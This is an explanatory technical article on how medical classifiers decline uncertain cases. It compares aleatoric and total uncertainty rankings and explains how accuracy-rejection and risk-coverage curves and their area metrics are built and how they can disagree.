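# Aleatoric versus total uncertainty for rejecting unfamiliar inputs: what the accuracy-rejection curve measures in medical classifiers

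## Why would a medical classifier decline a case?

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image of a patient, for example a photograph of a skin lesion or a scan of the retina, and returns a diagnosis. Developers make one by training a neural network on thousands of images that doctors have already labelled. Some classifiers also have a reject option: they can decline a case instead of giving it a label, and leave it to a clinician. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2010), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, argued that in healthcare it is safer to withhold a classification than to issue one with low confidence. They proposed comparing classifiers by a curve of accuracy on the retained cases against the rejection rate, which is the share of cases declined. (Coverage is the share still classified, so the two sum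 to one.)

The accuracy-rejection curve depends on which cases the classifier declines first. A developer can rank cases by aleatoric uncertainty alone or by total uncertainty, which also includes epistemic uncertainty. The two rankings can differ, and the choice affects which errors the classifier avoids and how it handles images unlike any in its training data.

### A fixed list of diagnoses

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019) set a public challenge to classify skin lesions by diagnosis from dermoscopic images. Dermoscopy is a skin imaging technique that helps trained users diagnose more accurately than by eye alone. The training set covers eight diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and the ordinary mole, or nevus. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, moles account for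 more than half of the 25,331 training images, while dermatofibroma and vascular lesions have fewer than 300 each.

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, describe the usual design of such a classifier. The network computes a raw score *z* for each diagnosis, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The diagnosis with the highest probability becomes the label. The probabilities are all positive and sum to one for any image, so the formula cannot return "none of these", and even a photograph of a teacup would get a diagnosis. With eight diagnoses, the highest probability is always at least 1/8.

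Of the 8,238 test images in the 2019 challenge, 2,047 belong to an "unknown" category that has no examples in the training set. A classifier that must choose one of the eight training labels will get all of these wrong. Researchers sometimes exclude such images from their evaluations, but a clinic cannot exclude patients in the same way. For example, *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* reports results on only the other 6,191 images because its classifier had no label for the unknown category.

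### An ambiguous mole, a rare growth and an unlisted disease

Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an input's label that would remain even if we knew the true probability of each class. Suppose 55% of patients whose lesions look exactly like the one in a picture have a mole and 45% have a melanoma. A doctor who knew those figures would still not know which of the two this patient has. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the figures themselves, as when the training data do not settle whether the split is 55 to 45 or 90 to 10. More data or a better model could reduce it. The total uncertainty of a prediction is the sum of the two.

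The uncertainty about the lesion just described, a known disease in an ambiguous picture, is mainly aleatoric. A classifier that always answers "mole" will be right 55% of the time, and no classifier that sees only the picture can do better. More training images will not help, because the picture lacks the information that would settle the question. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, de Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argue that, in theory, a second reading of the same heart recording gains nothing, so the clinic should make a new recording or gather other information. They caution that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty comes from an imperfect model, so in practice a clinician may well do better than the estimate suggests.

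Now suppose the image shows an unusual form of dermatofibroma. The training set has fewer than 300 images of the disease, and perhaps two or three of them look like this. A specialist might find the diagnosis obvious, in which case the aleatoric uncertainty is small. The epistemic uncertainty is large, because many different boundaries between dermatofibroma and similar conditions would fit so few examples. An ensemble, which is a set of networks trained for the same task, may well disagree about the image. The classifier can be right in this case too, and more examples would make it right more often. If the unusual form also resembles melanoma, both kinds of uncertainty are present.

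The classifier cannot be right about a disease that is not on its list. De Jong and colleagues would call this uncertainty epistemic, because a better model or a human expert could give a better answer. The definition does not quite fit, though, because the true probability of each of the eight listed diagnoses is zero, and the classifier's eight probabilities must sum to one. More images of the same eight diseases would not help either. A dermatologist may recognize the disease unmistakably from the image, so that the diagnosis has no aleatoric uncertainty, while the network splits its probability between two listed diseases that the lesion resembles and produces an output that looks just like the one for the ambiguous mole.

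The classifier may also assign nearly all its probability to one wrong diagnosis. Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, point out that deep learning models are often overconfident on such inputs. In the collection of remote dermatology cases from which they drew their data, the 26 most common conditions made up around 80% of cases, and hundreds of rarer conditions made up the rest. At that rate, a clinic would see one of these rarer conditions in about one of every five patients.

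### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A familiar (in-distribution) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) input comes from a different one. The unusual dermatofibroma is therefore familiar, though rare, and the unlisted disease is unfamiliar. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Guha Roy and colleagues counted the 26 conditions with more than 100 cases as familiar and the other 199 as unfamiliar. De Jong and colleagues concede that no exact boundary separates epistemic uncertainty caused by too few familiar examples from epistemic uncertainty caused by an unfamiliar input.

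Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on the classifier's training set. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used one chest X-ray classifier trained on frontal views and another trained on side views. The same side view was an unfamiliar input for the first classifier but not for the second.

An image can be unfamiliar because the conditions of imaging have changed while the diseases have stayed the same. The clinic has bought a new scanner, the picture is blurred, or the patients come from another hospital. In such cases the right answer is still on the list and the label can be correct. *NeuroPlast* gives an idea of the damage. Its authors trained a skin classifier on images from Vienna and applied it, without retraining, to images from Barcelona. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, so roughly two labels in three were still right.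 The average hides a worse result for the most dangerous disease: the share of melanomas that the classifier caught fell from 45.2% to 18.6%. (Two clinics may also differ in their mix of patients, so the whole drop need not come from the images themselves.)

A classifier may also decline a case because the disease is new to it, since even a technically perfect image can show a condition that isn't among the diagnoses it can give. Cao and colleagues simulated this by training on 10 of the 14 findings in a public chest X-ray collection and using images with the other four, which included collapsed lung and enlarged heart, as unfamiliar inputs.

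A classifier may also receive an irrelevant input, for which, as with a new disease, every diagnosis on its list is wrong. *DIAGNOSE* (2022) gives the example of everyday photographs mixed in with skin-lesion images, and Cao and colleagues mention a wrist X-ray sent to a chest classifier. A chest classifier that scores each finding separately could report no findings, but it cannot be relied on to do so. Wollek et al. (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, found that classifiers trained only on familiar images misclassified unfamiliar images as familiar, which increased false positives.

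Some of these kinds are harder to detect than others. In the benchmark by Cao and colleagues, many methods were adequate at detecting irrelevant and badly taken images, but for unseen diseases on chest X-rays, no method did significantly better than chance across the repeated trials. The methods therefore miss the unfamiliar inputs that look most like ordinary cases, and any label the classifier gives those inputs is wrong.

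### Chow's rule

The reject option, which lets a classifier decline a case, began with office machinery. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for a machine that reads printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on bank cheques. Printing deteriorates and circuits are noisy, so the machine needed a way to set aside characters it could not read reliably. Chow returned to the problem in a 1970 paper. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers.

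The rule compares two costs. Let *m*(*x*) be the highest of the true class probabilities for an input *x*. If the classifier names that class, it is right with probability *m*(*x*) and wrong with probability 1 − *m*(*x*). Let a correct label cost 0, a wrong label 1, and a declined case *t*, somewhere in between. Naming the class then costs 1 − *m*(*x*) on average, and declining costs *t*. So the classifier should decline whenever 1 − *m*(*x*) > *t*, or equivalently

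*m*(*x*) < 1 − *t*.

A clinic that considers a wrong diagnosis ten times as bad as a referral would set *t* = 0.1 and decline every case whose highest probability is below 0.9. It would refer the ambiguous mole, whose highest probability is 0.55, to a doctor.

Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. The gain has a price, because declining also discards labels that would have been correct. Of 100 lesions like the ambiguous mole, declining them all avoids 45 errors and gives up 55 right answers. The 1970 paper contains a more surprising result. If *R*(*t*) is the rejection rate at threshold *t*, the error rate is

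*E*(*t*) = −∫₀ᵗ *s* d*R*(*s*),

which means that one can calculate how often the machine errs from how often it declines, without checking a single answer.

This calculation is possible only because it uses the true probabilities. Chow acknowledged in 1957 that his method requires the statistics of the printing noise in advance and that a realistic estimate is usually hard to get, and in 1970 that the distributions are not completely known in most tasks. A trained network only estimates the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when these estimates contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

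Franc and Paplham (2025) explain in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* that the classical rule deals only with aleatoric uncertainty, because there is no epistemic uncertainty when the true distribution is known. For the realistic case of limited training data, they describe two other rules. One declines a case when total uncertainty is too high. The other, which they propose, declines when the learned model is likely to do much worse than an ideal model that knew the true distribution, which is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Their rule would classify the ambiguous mole, since even the ideal model could only guess, and would send the unusual dermatofibroma to a doctor.

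Chow also assumes that the list of possible characters is complete. Their probabilities sum to one before the machine reads anything, so it must treat every mark on the paper as one of them. The model has no category for an ink blot or, in medicine, for an unlisted disease. *SCOD* (2024) calls this the closed-world assumption, meaning that training and test cases come from the same distribution.

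### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar inputs

To decline cases, a classifier needs a score that ranks which to decline first, and developers have used such scores for two purposes. One is to find likely errors so that the classifier labels only the cases it can probably get right, which is called selective prediction or selective classification. The other is to find unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the classifier would label them correctly. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) distinguishes familiar but difficult samples, the first target, from out-of-distribution samples, the second.

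*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, makes a related distinction between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, and novelty rejection covers inputs too different from the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same terms. Ambiguity is broader here than aleatoric uncertainty, since Hendrickx and colleagues include cases where the type of model is too simple for the problem. They also observe that a separate filter, which never sees the classifier's output, typically serves only for novelty rejection. Such a filter can compare an image with the training set, but it cannot detect when the classifier gives two diagnoses similar scores.

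Detecting unfamiliar inputs overlaps with detecting errors, because an image of an unlisted disease is both unfamiliar and certain to be mislabelled. But an ambiguous mole is familiar and quite likely to be mislabelled, and an image from a new scanner can be unfamiliar and still be labelled correctly. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 64 of 80 images from its home clinic and 13 of 20 from a new clinic, and the staff have time to review 20 cases. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would send them the 20 images from the new clinic, and accuracy on the rest would be 64 out of 80, or 80%. A perfect detector of errors would send them 20 of the 23 mislabelled images, and accuracy on the rest would be 77 out of 80, or about 96%.

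The second may not always be the better choice for the hospital. Cao and colleagues argue that a safe system should withhold a diagnosis on any case outside its validated expertise, and until someone checks the labels from the new clinic, nobody knows that 13 of them are right.

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) studies a task that penalises both accepting an unfamiliar input and mislabelling a familiar one. Improving detection of unfamiliar inputs often worsened performance on this combined task, because methods designed only for detection do not account for errors on familiar inputs. The best-performing method varied with the share of unfamiliar inputs, their source and the relative penalties for the two errors.

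A single number per case may not be enough to decide when to decline. For the combined problem of catching errors and unfamiliar inputs, *SCOD* derives a selector that uses two quantities: the classifier's risk of error on the case, assuming the case is familiar, and the ratio of the case's likelihood under the unfamiliar distribution to its likelihood under the familiar one. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) finds that current metrics still largely measure error detection and the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately, although both problems arise in the same stream of patients once a classifier is deployed.

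## How are the accuracy-rejection curve and its area constructed?

An accuracy-rejection curve measures how well a score finds errors. To draw one, a developer needs a trained classifier, an uncertainty score for each case, and a test set that comes with the right answers. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure, which amounts to four steps:

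1. The classifier labels every test case, and the developer computes the uncertainty of each.
2. The developer sorts the cases by uncertainty.
3. The accuracy on all the cases gives the first point of the curve, at a rejection rate of zero.
4. The classifier declines the most uncertain case, then the next most uncertain, and so on. At each step the developer recomputes the accuracy on the remaining cases and plots it against the share declined.

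Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score leaves the curve unchanged. The right answers serve for counting errors and have no influence on the order. (A developer can also plot precision or recall in place of accuracy.)

To compare aleatoric with total uncertainty, the developer runs steps 2 to 4 twice on the same labels, once with each score. Both curves start at the same accuracy and differ only because the classifier rejects patients in a different order under each score.

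### Curves that cross, diverge or run parallel

Nadeem and colleagues developed the accuracy-rejection curve for gene-expression data. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, and a classifier can use these measurements to tell a tumour from healthy tissue. Researchers had compared such classifiers by their accuracy on all samples, and generally assumed that the classifiers would rank the same with a reject option. To test this, they trained five types of classifier, including a random forest and two support vector machines. They divided the range of predicted probabilities into 500 rejection regions, from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.2%, and plotted accuracy against rejection rate.

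The classifier that is most accurate without rejection may not be the most accurate once it can reject cases. In one experiment with 50 training examples, a support vector machine labelled about 87% of cases correctly without rejection and a random forest 85%. When each rejected half of the cases, the random forest was more accurate on the remaining cases.

Nadeem and colleagues sorted pairs of curves into three types. Crossing curves intersect, so the better classifier depends on the rejection rate. Diverging curves start close together and separate as the classifiers reject more cases. Parallel curves stay about the same distance apart. Of 90 experiments, 43 had crossing curves, 64 had diverging curves and 22 had parallel curves. The counts add up to more than 90 because each experiment compared several classifiers and could contain more than one type.

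How often the curves crossed or ran parallel depended heavily on the data. Of the 72 experiments on purely synthetic data, 40 had crossing curves and 12 had parallel ones. The other 18 experiments used data simulated from the statistics of real colon cancer, lymphoid cancer and leukaemia samples. Results were reported for 16 of the 18, of which 10 had parallel curves and 3 had crossing ones, so the overall count probably overstates how often curves cross with patient data. However, Nadeem and colleagues also plotted curves for three sets of real patients, and some crossed for lymphoid cancer and for colon cancer.

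A hospital that requires 95% accuracy can use the curves to find the classifier that reaches it at the lowest rejection rate. If its staff can review 20% of cases, it can instead choose the classifier with the highest accuracy at that rejection rate. When the curves cross and the hospital has set neither a required accuracy nor a rejection rate, no classifier is clearly best. Nadeem and colleagues suggested that the area under the curve, which they named the AU-ARC, might help here, as the area under the ROC curve had for ordinary classifiers, but they left this to future work.

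In *Robustness and uncertainty*, Detavernier and De Bock (2025) compared two scores on a breast cancer dataset: an entropy-based uncertainty score and a robustness score, which measures how far the model could change before its prediction changed. The two accuracy-rejection curves crossed. The uncertainty score did slightly better by area, with 0.9968 against 0.9961 for the robustness score.

### The area for ten cases

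Since the curve consists of separate points, Detavernier and De Bock calculate the area as the average of the accuracies at all the rejection rates. For example, suppose a classifier labels ten images, which are then ranked from most to least certain, and the labels at ranks 4, 9 and 10 are wrong.

| Rank | Label | Accuracy when retaining the cases down to this rank | Weight in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
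| 1 | right | 1.000 | 0.293 |
| 2 | right | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| 3 | right | 1.000 | 0.143 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.750 | 0.110 |
| 5 | right | 0.800 | 0.085 |
| 6 | right | 0.833 | 0.065 |
| 7 | right | 0.857 | 0.048 |
| 8 | right | 0.875 | 0.034 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.778 | 0.021 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.700 | 0.010 |

The curve is constructed by rejecting cases one at a time from the bottom of the table, starting with the least certain. Without rejection, accuracy is 0.70. The two least certain cases are both errors, and rejecting them raises accuracy to 0.875. The next four cases were classified correctly, so rejecting them lowers accuracy to 0.75. Rejecting the error at rank 4 then raises it to 1. The average of the ten accuracies is 0.859.

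If the error at rank 4 moves to rank 1, the classifier's most confident prediction is wrong. The area falls to 0.676, even though there are still three errors and two of them are still at the bottom. In the ideal order, the errors are at ranks 8, 9 and 10, and the area is 0.935.

### Why the most certain cases count most

The fall from 0.859 to 0.676 follows from the way the averaging works. When the classifier retains *k* cases, each correct label among them adds 1/*k* to the accuracy. The case at rank *j* is among the retained cases for every *k* from *j* up to the size of the test set, *n*. If its label is right, it therefore adds

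*w*ⱼ = (1/*n*) × (1/*j* + 1/(*j* + 1) + … + 1/*n*)

to the area. The last column of the table shows these weights for *n* = 10. They add up to one, so the area equals one minus the weights of the errors. In the original order that is 1 − 0.110 − 0.021 − 0.010 = 0.859. An error at rank 1 costs 0.293, which is more than errors at all of ranks 5 to 10 would cost together.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the same weights for the version of the curve that plots errors. They also show that as the test set grows, the weight of a case approaches −ln *q* times the average weight, where *q* is the share of cases at least as certain as that one. A case at the edge of the most certain 1% counts 4.6 times as much as the average, and a case in the middle of the order counts 0.69 times as much. In a test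 set of 10,000, the most certain case counts 9.8 times as much as the average.

The area thus depends most on the cases a hospital is least likely to decline, so small differences in area can come from very few cases. If an error and a correct label at neighbouring ranks *j* and *j* + 1 swap places, the area changes by 1/(*nj*). The breast cancer comparison above had a test set of roughly 270 cases, so one swap between ranks 5 and 6 would change the area by 0.0007, which is the whole difference between the two scores.

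### Random and ideal orders

The natural baseline for judging an area of 0.859 is a classifier that rejects cases in random order. Its retained cases are a random sample of all the cases, so their expected accuracy is the same at every rejection rate and the expected curve is flat. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies the identification of molecules from mass spectra, expresses this baseline as a constant risk equal to the overall error rate. For the ten cases, random rejection gives an expected area of 0.70. The order with an error at rank 1 has a lower area, 0.676, even though it puts two of its three errors last.

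The upper reference is the order that declines every error before any correct label. Let *e* be the error rate without rejection. As long as coverage *c* is above 1 − *e*, the classifier still retains all its correct labels, so its accuracy is (1 − *e*)/*c*. Below that coverage no errors remain and accuracy is 1. For a large test set, the area is the integral of this curve over all coverages:

(1 − *e*) + (1 − *e*) × ∫ d*c*/*c* = (1 − *e*)(1 − ln(1 − *e*)),

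where the integral runs from 1 − *e* to 1. With an error rate of 30% the ideal area is 0.950, a little above the 0.935 for ten cases. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, checked the approximation on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 100 categories, where their classifier had an error rate of about 29%. They measured the area above the ideal curve, which was 0.04802 by exact summation and 0.04800 by the integral. The formula also holds for a test set that mixes in unfamiliar cases, with *e* as the error rate on the whole mixture.

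It may be impossible for any real score to reach the ideal order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses the same upper bound, measures the gap between it and a real classifier at each coverage, and notes that the bound assumes no irreducible noise in the labels. This assumption fails for the ambiguous mole. In a test set of lesions that all look exactly like it, no score computed from the pictures could separate the errors from the correct labels, so the expected area is no higher than the accuracy, 0.55, whereas the ideal formula gives 0.88.

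The two references also show that the area depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its ranking. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) gives an example of two classifiers with the same area of 0.05 above the curve, which corresponds to an AU-ARC of 0.95. One has a 30% error rate and an ideal ranking, and the other has a 5% error rate and rejects cases at random.

A classifier that becomes more accurate can gain area even if its uncertainty ranking gets worse. If further training corrects the labels at ranks 9 and 10 in the ten-case example and changes nothing else, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and the area from 0.859 to 0.890. But the only remaining error, at rank 4, is ranked as more certain than six correct labels. The AUROC with errors as the positives, which is the probability that a random error has a higher uncertainty than a random correct label,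 falls from 0.81 to 0.33, so the new ranking is worse than chance at finding errors. The classifier is still better than before, because the training corrected two labels and introduced no new errors.

### Choices that change the number

Two developers can compute different areas from the same labels and scores, for example if they treat the curve's endpoint differently. When the classifier rejects every input, its accuracy is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Nadeem and colleagues set it to 100%, so all their curves end at the same point. The average used above leaves the endpoint out and gives 0.859. Including the endpoint and joining the points with straight lines gives 0.874.

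*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also joins the points with straight lines, but it stops at one retained case and divides the area by the width of the range covered, which would give 0.860 for the ten cases. The paper also describes a problem with combining results from cross-validation, in which a developer trains several classifiers and tests each on a different part of the data. Each classifier had its own calibration, so a confidence of 0.9 from one did not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Pooling all the cases into one curve can therefore give a noticeably different area from averaging the areas of the separate curves.

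The choice of endpoint matters more when the most certain label is wrong. For the order with an error at rank 1, the plain average is 0.676 and the Pap smear method gives 0.712. If accuracy is assumed to stay at its last value, zero, until full rejection, the area is 0.641. These differences shrink as the test set grows, if all the scores are distinct.

Confidence scores are often tied, because neural networks tend to give many cases a confidence of exactly 1, at least at the precision the computer stores. According to *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), two widely copied programs mishandled such ties. One put tied cases in an arbitrary order, which added random noise to the curve. The other ended the curve at the last real threshold and counted the risk beyond it as zero. If 30% of cases share the top score, no threshold can separate them, and the second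 program would record perfect accuracy over that stretch. The corrected program moves from one distinct score to the next and extends the last observed risk to the end of the curve.

*ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders of the tied cases instead. Suppose the classifier has already retained *t* cases with *a* errors, and the next *g* cases, with *b* errors among them, all have the same score. After *j* of these, the expected error rate is

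(*a* + *jb*/*g*) / (*t* + *j*).

If the first four of the ten cases were tied, the expected error rate would be 1/4 at each of the first four steps, and the area would be 0.784. The area would instead be 0.859 if the sorting software happened to put the error fourth, and 0.676 if it put the error first.

Another choice is whether to decline cases by score or by count. Some researchers plot accuracy for all cases with a confidence above 0.5, then above 0.6, and so on. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, object that this depends too much on how each model scales its probabilities. One model may give easy cases a confidence of 0.99 while another gives the same cases 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 would keep all of them for the first model and none for the second, even if both models ranked the cases identically.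 An accuracy-rejection curve makes the comparison fairer by declining the same number of cases from each model.

The right-hand end of the curve is also noisy. If the true accuracy on the retained cases is 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about one percentage point with 1,000 cases left and more than nine points with ten left. Nadeem and colleagues used colon cancer data from 62 patients, and tenfold cross-validation tests only about six of them at a time. They averaged 100 such curves to get a smooth one, but all 100 came from the same 62 patients.

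Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, leave out the tail by measuring the area between the ideal curve and the actual one only up to a rejection rate of 80%. Beyond that, they argue, each error counts for too much, and a medical system that declines so many cases would be of little use. With this cutoff, no case in a large test set can have more than about twice the average weight. The 80% limit is a judgement, however, and a hospital that can review only one case in ten might prefer a much lower one.

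### Risk-coverage curves and corrected areas

Much of the research instead uses the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the retained cases, called the selective risk, against coverage, the share of cases retained. Geifman and colleagues summarise it by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which they define as the average selective risk over all thresholds. Lower values are better. If both areas use the same points, the AURC equals one minus the AU-ARC. In their CIFAR-100 example, the selective risk fell from about 0.29 at full coverage to about 0.06 when the classifier rejected half of the photographs.

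*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the AURC as an estimate of the expected error rate on retained cases when coverage is chosen uniformly at random from 0 to 1. No clinic would choose its coverage this way. For a clinic that expects to reject between 10% and 20% of its cases, only a tenth of the curve is relevant, but most of the area comes from the rest.

Researchers have proposed several corrections to the area. Geifman and colleagues subtract the AURC of the ideal ranking from the actual AURC and call the difference the excess AURC. The best AURC a classifier can reach worsens as its accuracy falls, but a perfect ranking always has an excess AURC of zero. The excess AURC of a random ranking still depends on the error rate, and is about 0.25 when the error rate is 30% and about 0.05 when it is 5%.

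*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* therefore divides the excess by the value it would have for a random ranking:

normalised AURC = (AURC − ideal AURC) / (error rate − ideal AURC).

An ideal ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1, whatever the classifier's accuracy. *When should we trust the annotation?* uses the same formula but calls it relative AURC. The correction puts classifiers with different error rates on one scale, but it keeps the steep weights, so an error at the top of the ranking still raises the score far more than one lower down.

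*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) plots a different curve, the combined error rate of the classifier and an expert who takes over each rejected case and is assumed to always answer correctly. A random ranking gives a straight line from the base error rate down to zero, because each rejection removes the same expected number of errors. The prediction rejection ratio is the area between this line and the actual curve, divided by the area between the line and the ideal curve. It is 1 for an ideal ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative if the classifier tends to be more uncertain about its correct labels than about its errors.

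Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace the problem of the steep weights to the denominator of the selective risk, which is the number of retained cases. Dividing by this number is right for a patient who has just received a label and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, but they argue that it is unsuitable for judging a system over all thresholds because it ignores the patients the system declined. Their generalised risk divides the number of errors among the retained cases by the number of all cases, which gives the share of all patients who get a wrong label that nobody reviews.

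The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, is the average of this share over all coverages. With errors as the positives in the AUROC and *A* as the accuracy without rejection,

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *A*(1 − *A*) + ½(1 − *A*)².

In the AUGRC, the weight of an error decreases linearly from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The AUGRC always improves when the ranking improves and accuracy stays the same, or when accuracy improves and the AUROC stays the same. The AURC has neither property. Traub and colleagues constructed a 20-case example in which one classifier had lower accuracy and a lower AUROC than another but a better AURC.

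They also found this with a real classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. The method with the lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and four high-confidence ones accounted for the first four peaks in its selective risk. Both methods' high-confidence errors were on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. If the same holds for medical images, a few mistakes by the doctors who labelled the test set could determine which uncertainty score appears best.

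Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores across six datasets, and replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets. Both rankings were stable when they resampled the test data, so the changes were not due to sampling. The choice of measure therefore matters, but the AUGRC is not necessarily better for every purpose. For example, a hospital that plans to retain only its most certain cases has good reason to care about errors among those cases.

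Malinin and colleagues' curve for the classifier and the expert together is the generalised risk curve read from right to left. Putting the AUGRC formula into the prediction rejection ratio gives a simple result:

prediction rejection ratio = 2 × AUROC − 1.

The ratio therefore contains no information beyond the AUROC for finding errors. Malinin and colleagues recommend it because it does not depend on accuracy, which they say makes models with different error rates comparable. Ashukha and colleagues reject such comparisons because each model makes its own errors, so each AUROC measures performance on a different detection task. The classifier whose labels at ranks 9 and 10 improved with training supports their objection. Its ratio fell from 0.62 to −0.33 because it stopped making the errors that were easy to detect.

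The measures give conflicting results when applied to different orders of the ten cases, as follows. Higher is better for the AU-ARC and the rejection ratio, and lower is better for the other three.

| Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AU-ARC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC | Prediction rejection ratio | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10 | 0.70 | 0.859 | 0.076 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.085 |
| 4, 7, 8 | 0.70 | 0.809 | 0.126 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.125 |
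| 1, 9, 10 | 0.70 | 0.676 | 0.259 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.115 |
| 4 only | 0.90 | 0.890 | 0.100 | 1.11 | −0.33 | 0.065 |

The first three rows resemble a comparison of aleatoric with total uncertainty on one ensemble, because the labels and the accuracy stay the same and only the order changes. Then subtracting the ideal area or rescaling cannot change which order scores better, so the excess and normalised AURC always agree with the AU-ARC. The rejection ratio and the AUGRC also always agree with each other, but the two groups can disagree, as they do in the second and third rows. The AU-ARC is better for errors at ranks 4, 7 and 8, because none is at the very top, whereas the AUGRC is better for errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, because two of the three are the first cases the classifier would decline.

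## How are the uncertainties computed, and why can they rank patients differently?

To rank patients by aleatoric uncertainty and by total uncertainty, a developer needs more than one prediction for each patient.

### Several predictions for one patient

The most direct method is an ensemble, in which a developer trains the same network several times on the same images, starting from different random weights each time. The trained networks, called members, give similar probabilities when the training images are enough to determine the diagnosis, and can give very different ones otherwise. Five to ten members usually perform well, according to *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024). Training ten members takes ten times as much computation as training one.

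Dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. During training, the software switches off a random selection of units at every step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves this switching on after training and passes the same image through the network repeatedly. Each pass uses a different selection of units, so it gives different probabilities. De Jong and colleagues used 50 passes per image. They also tested two related methods: DropConnect, which switches off single connections instead of whole units, and Flipout, which learns an average and a spread for each weight and draws new weights for every pass. The Laplace approximation also trains one network, then fits a bell-shaped distribution around its weights and draws the members from that distribution.

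All these methods approximate how probable each possible set of weights is, given the training data. A ten-member ensemble is a coarse sample of those sets. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues expect such a sample to systematically miss the less probable sets, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular.

Whichever method the developer uses, the result for one patient is *M* lists of probabilities, *p*¹ to *p*ᴹ, each with one probability for each of the *K* diagnoses. (A dropout pass counts as a member here.) The classifier averages the lists,

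*p̄* = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*ᵐ,

and its label is the diagnosis with the highest average probability.

### Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual measure of how spread out a list of probabilities is, its entropy, is

*H*(*p*) = −Σₖ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has probability 1, and it is largest, at ln *K*, when all *K* diagnoses are equally probable. The maximum is 0.693 for two diagnoses and 2.079 for eight. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Some papers use base 2 and report bits instead, which rescales every score but doesn't change the order of the patients.

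The three uncertainties are then:

- total = *H*(*p̄*), the entropy of the average;
- aleatoric = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ᵐ), the average of the entropies;
- epistemic = total − aleatoric.

If one member had the true probabilities and we knew which one, no epistemic uncertainty would be left, and the entropy of that member's prediction would be purely aleatoric. Since we don't know which member that is, the aleatoric formula averages the entropy over all members.

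Writing out the difference gives

epistemic = (1/*M*) Σₘ Σₖ *p*ᵐₖ ln(*p*ᵐₖ / *p̄*ₖ),

which is the average divergence of the members from their own mean. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. Its other name is mutual information. Suppose someone picks a member at random and then draws a diagnosis from that member's probabilities. The mutual information is how much the diagnosis reveals, on average, about which member it came from. If all the members are identical, the diagnosis reveals nothing.

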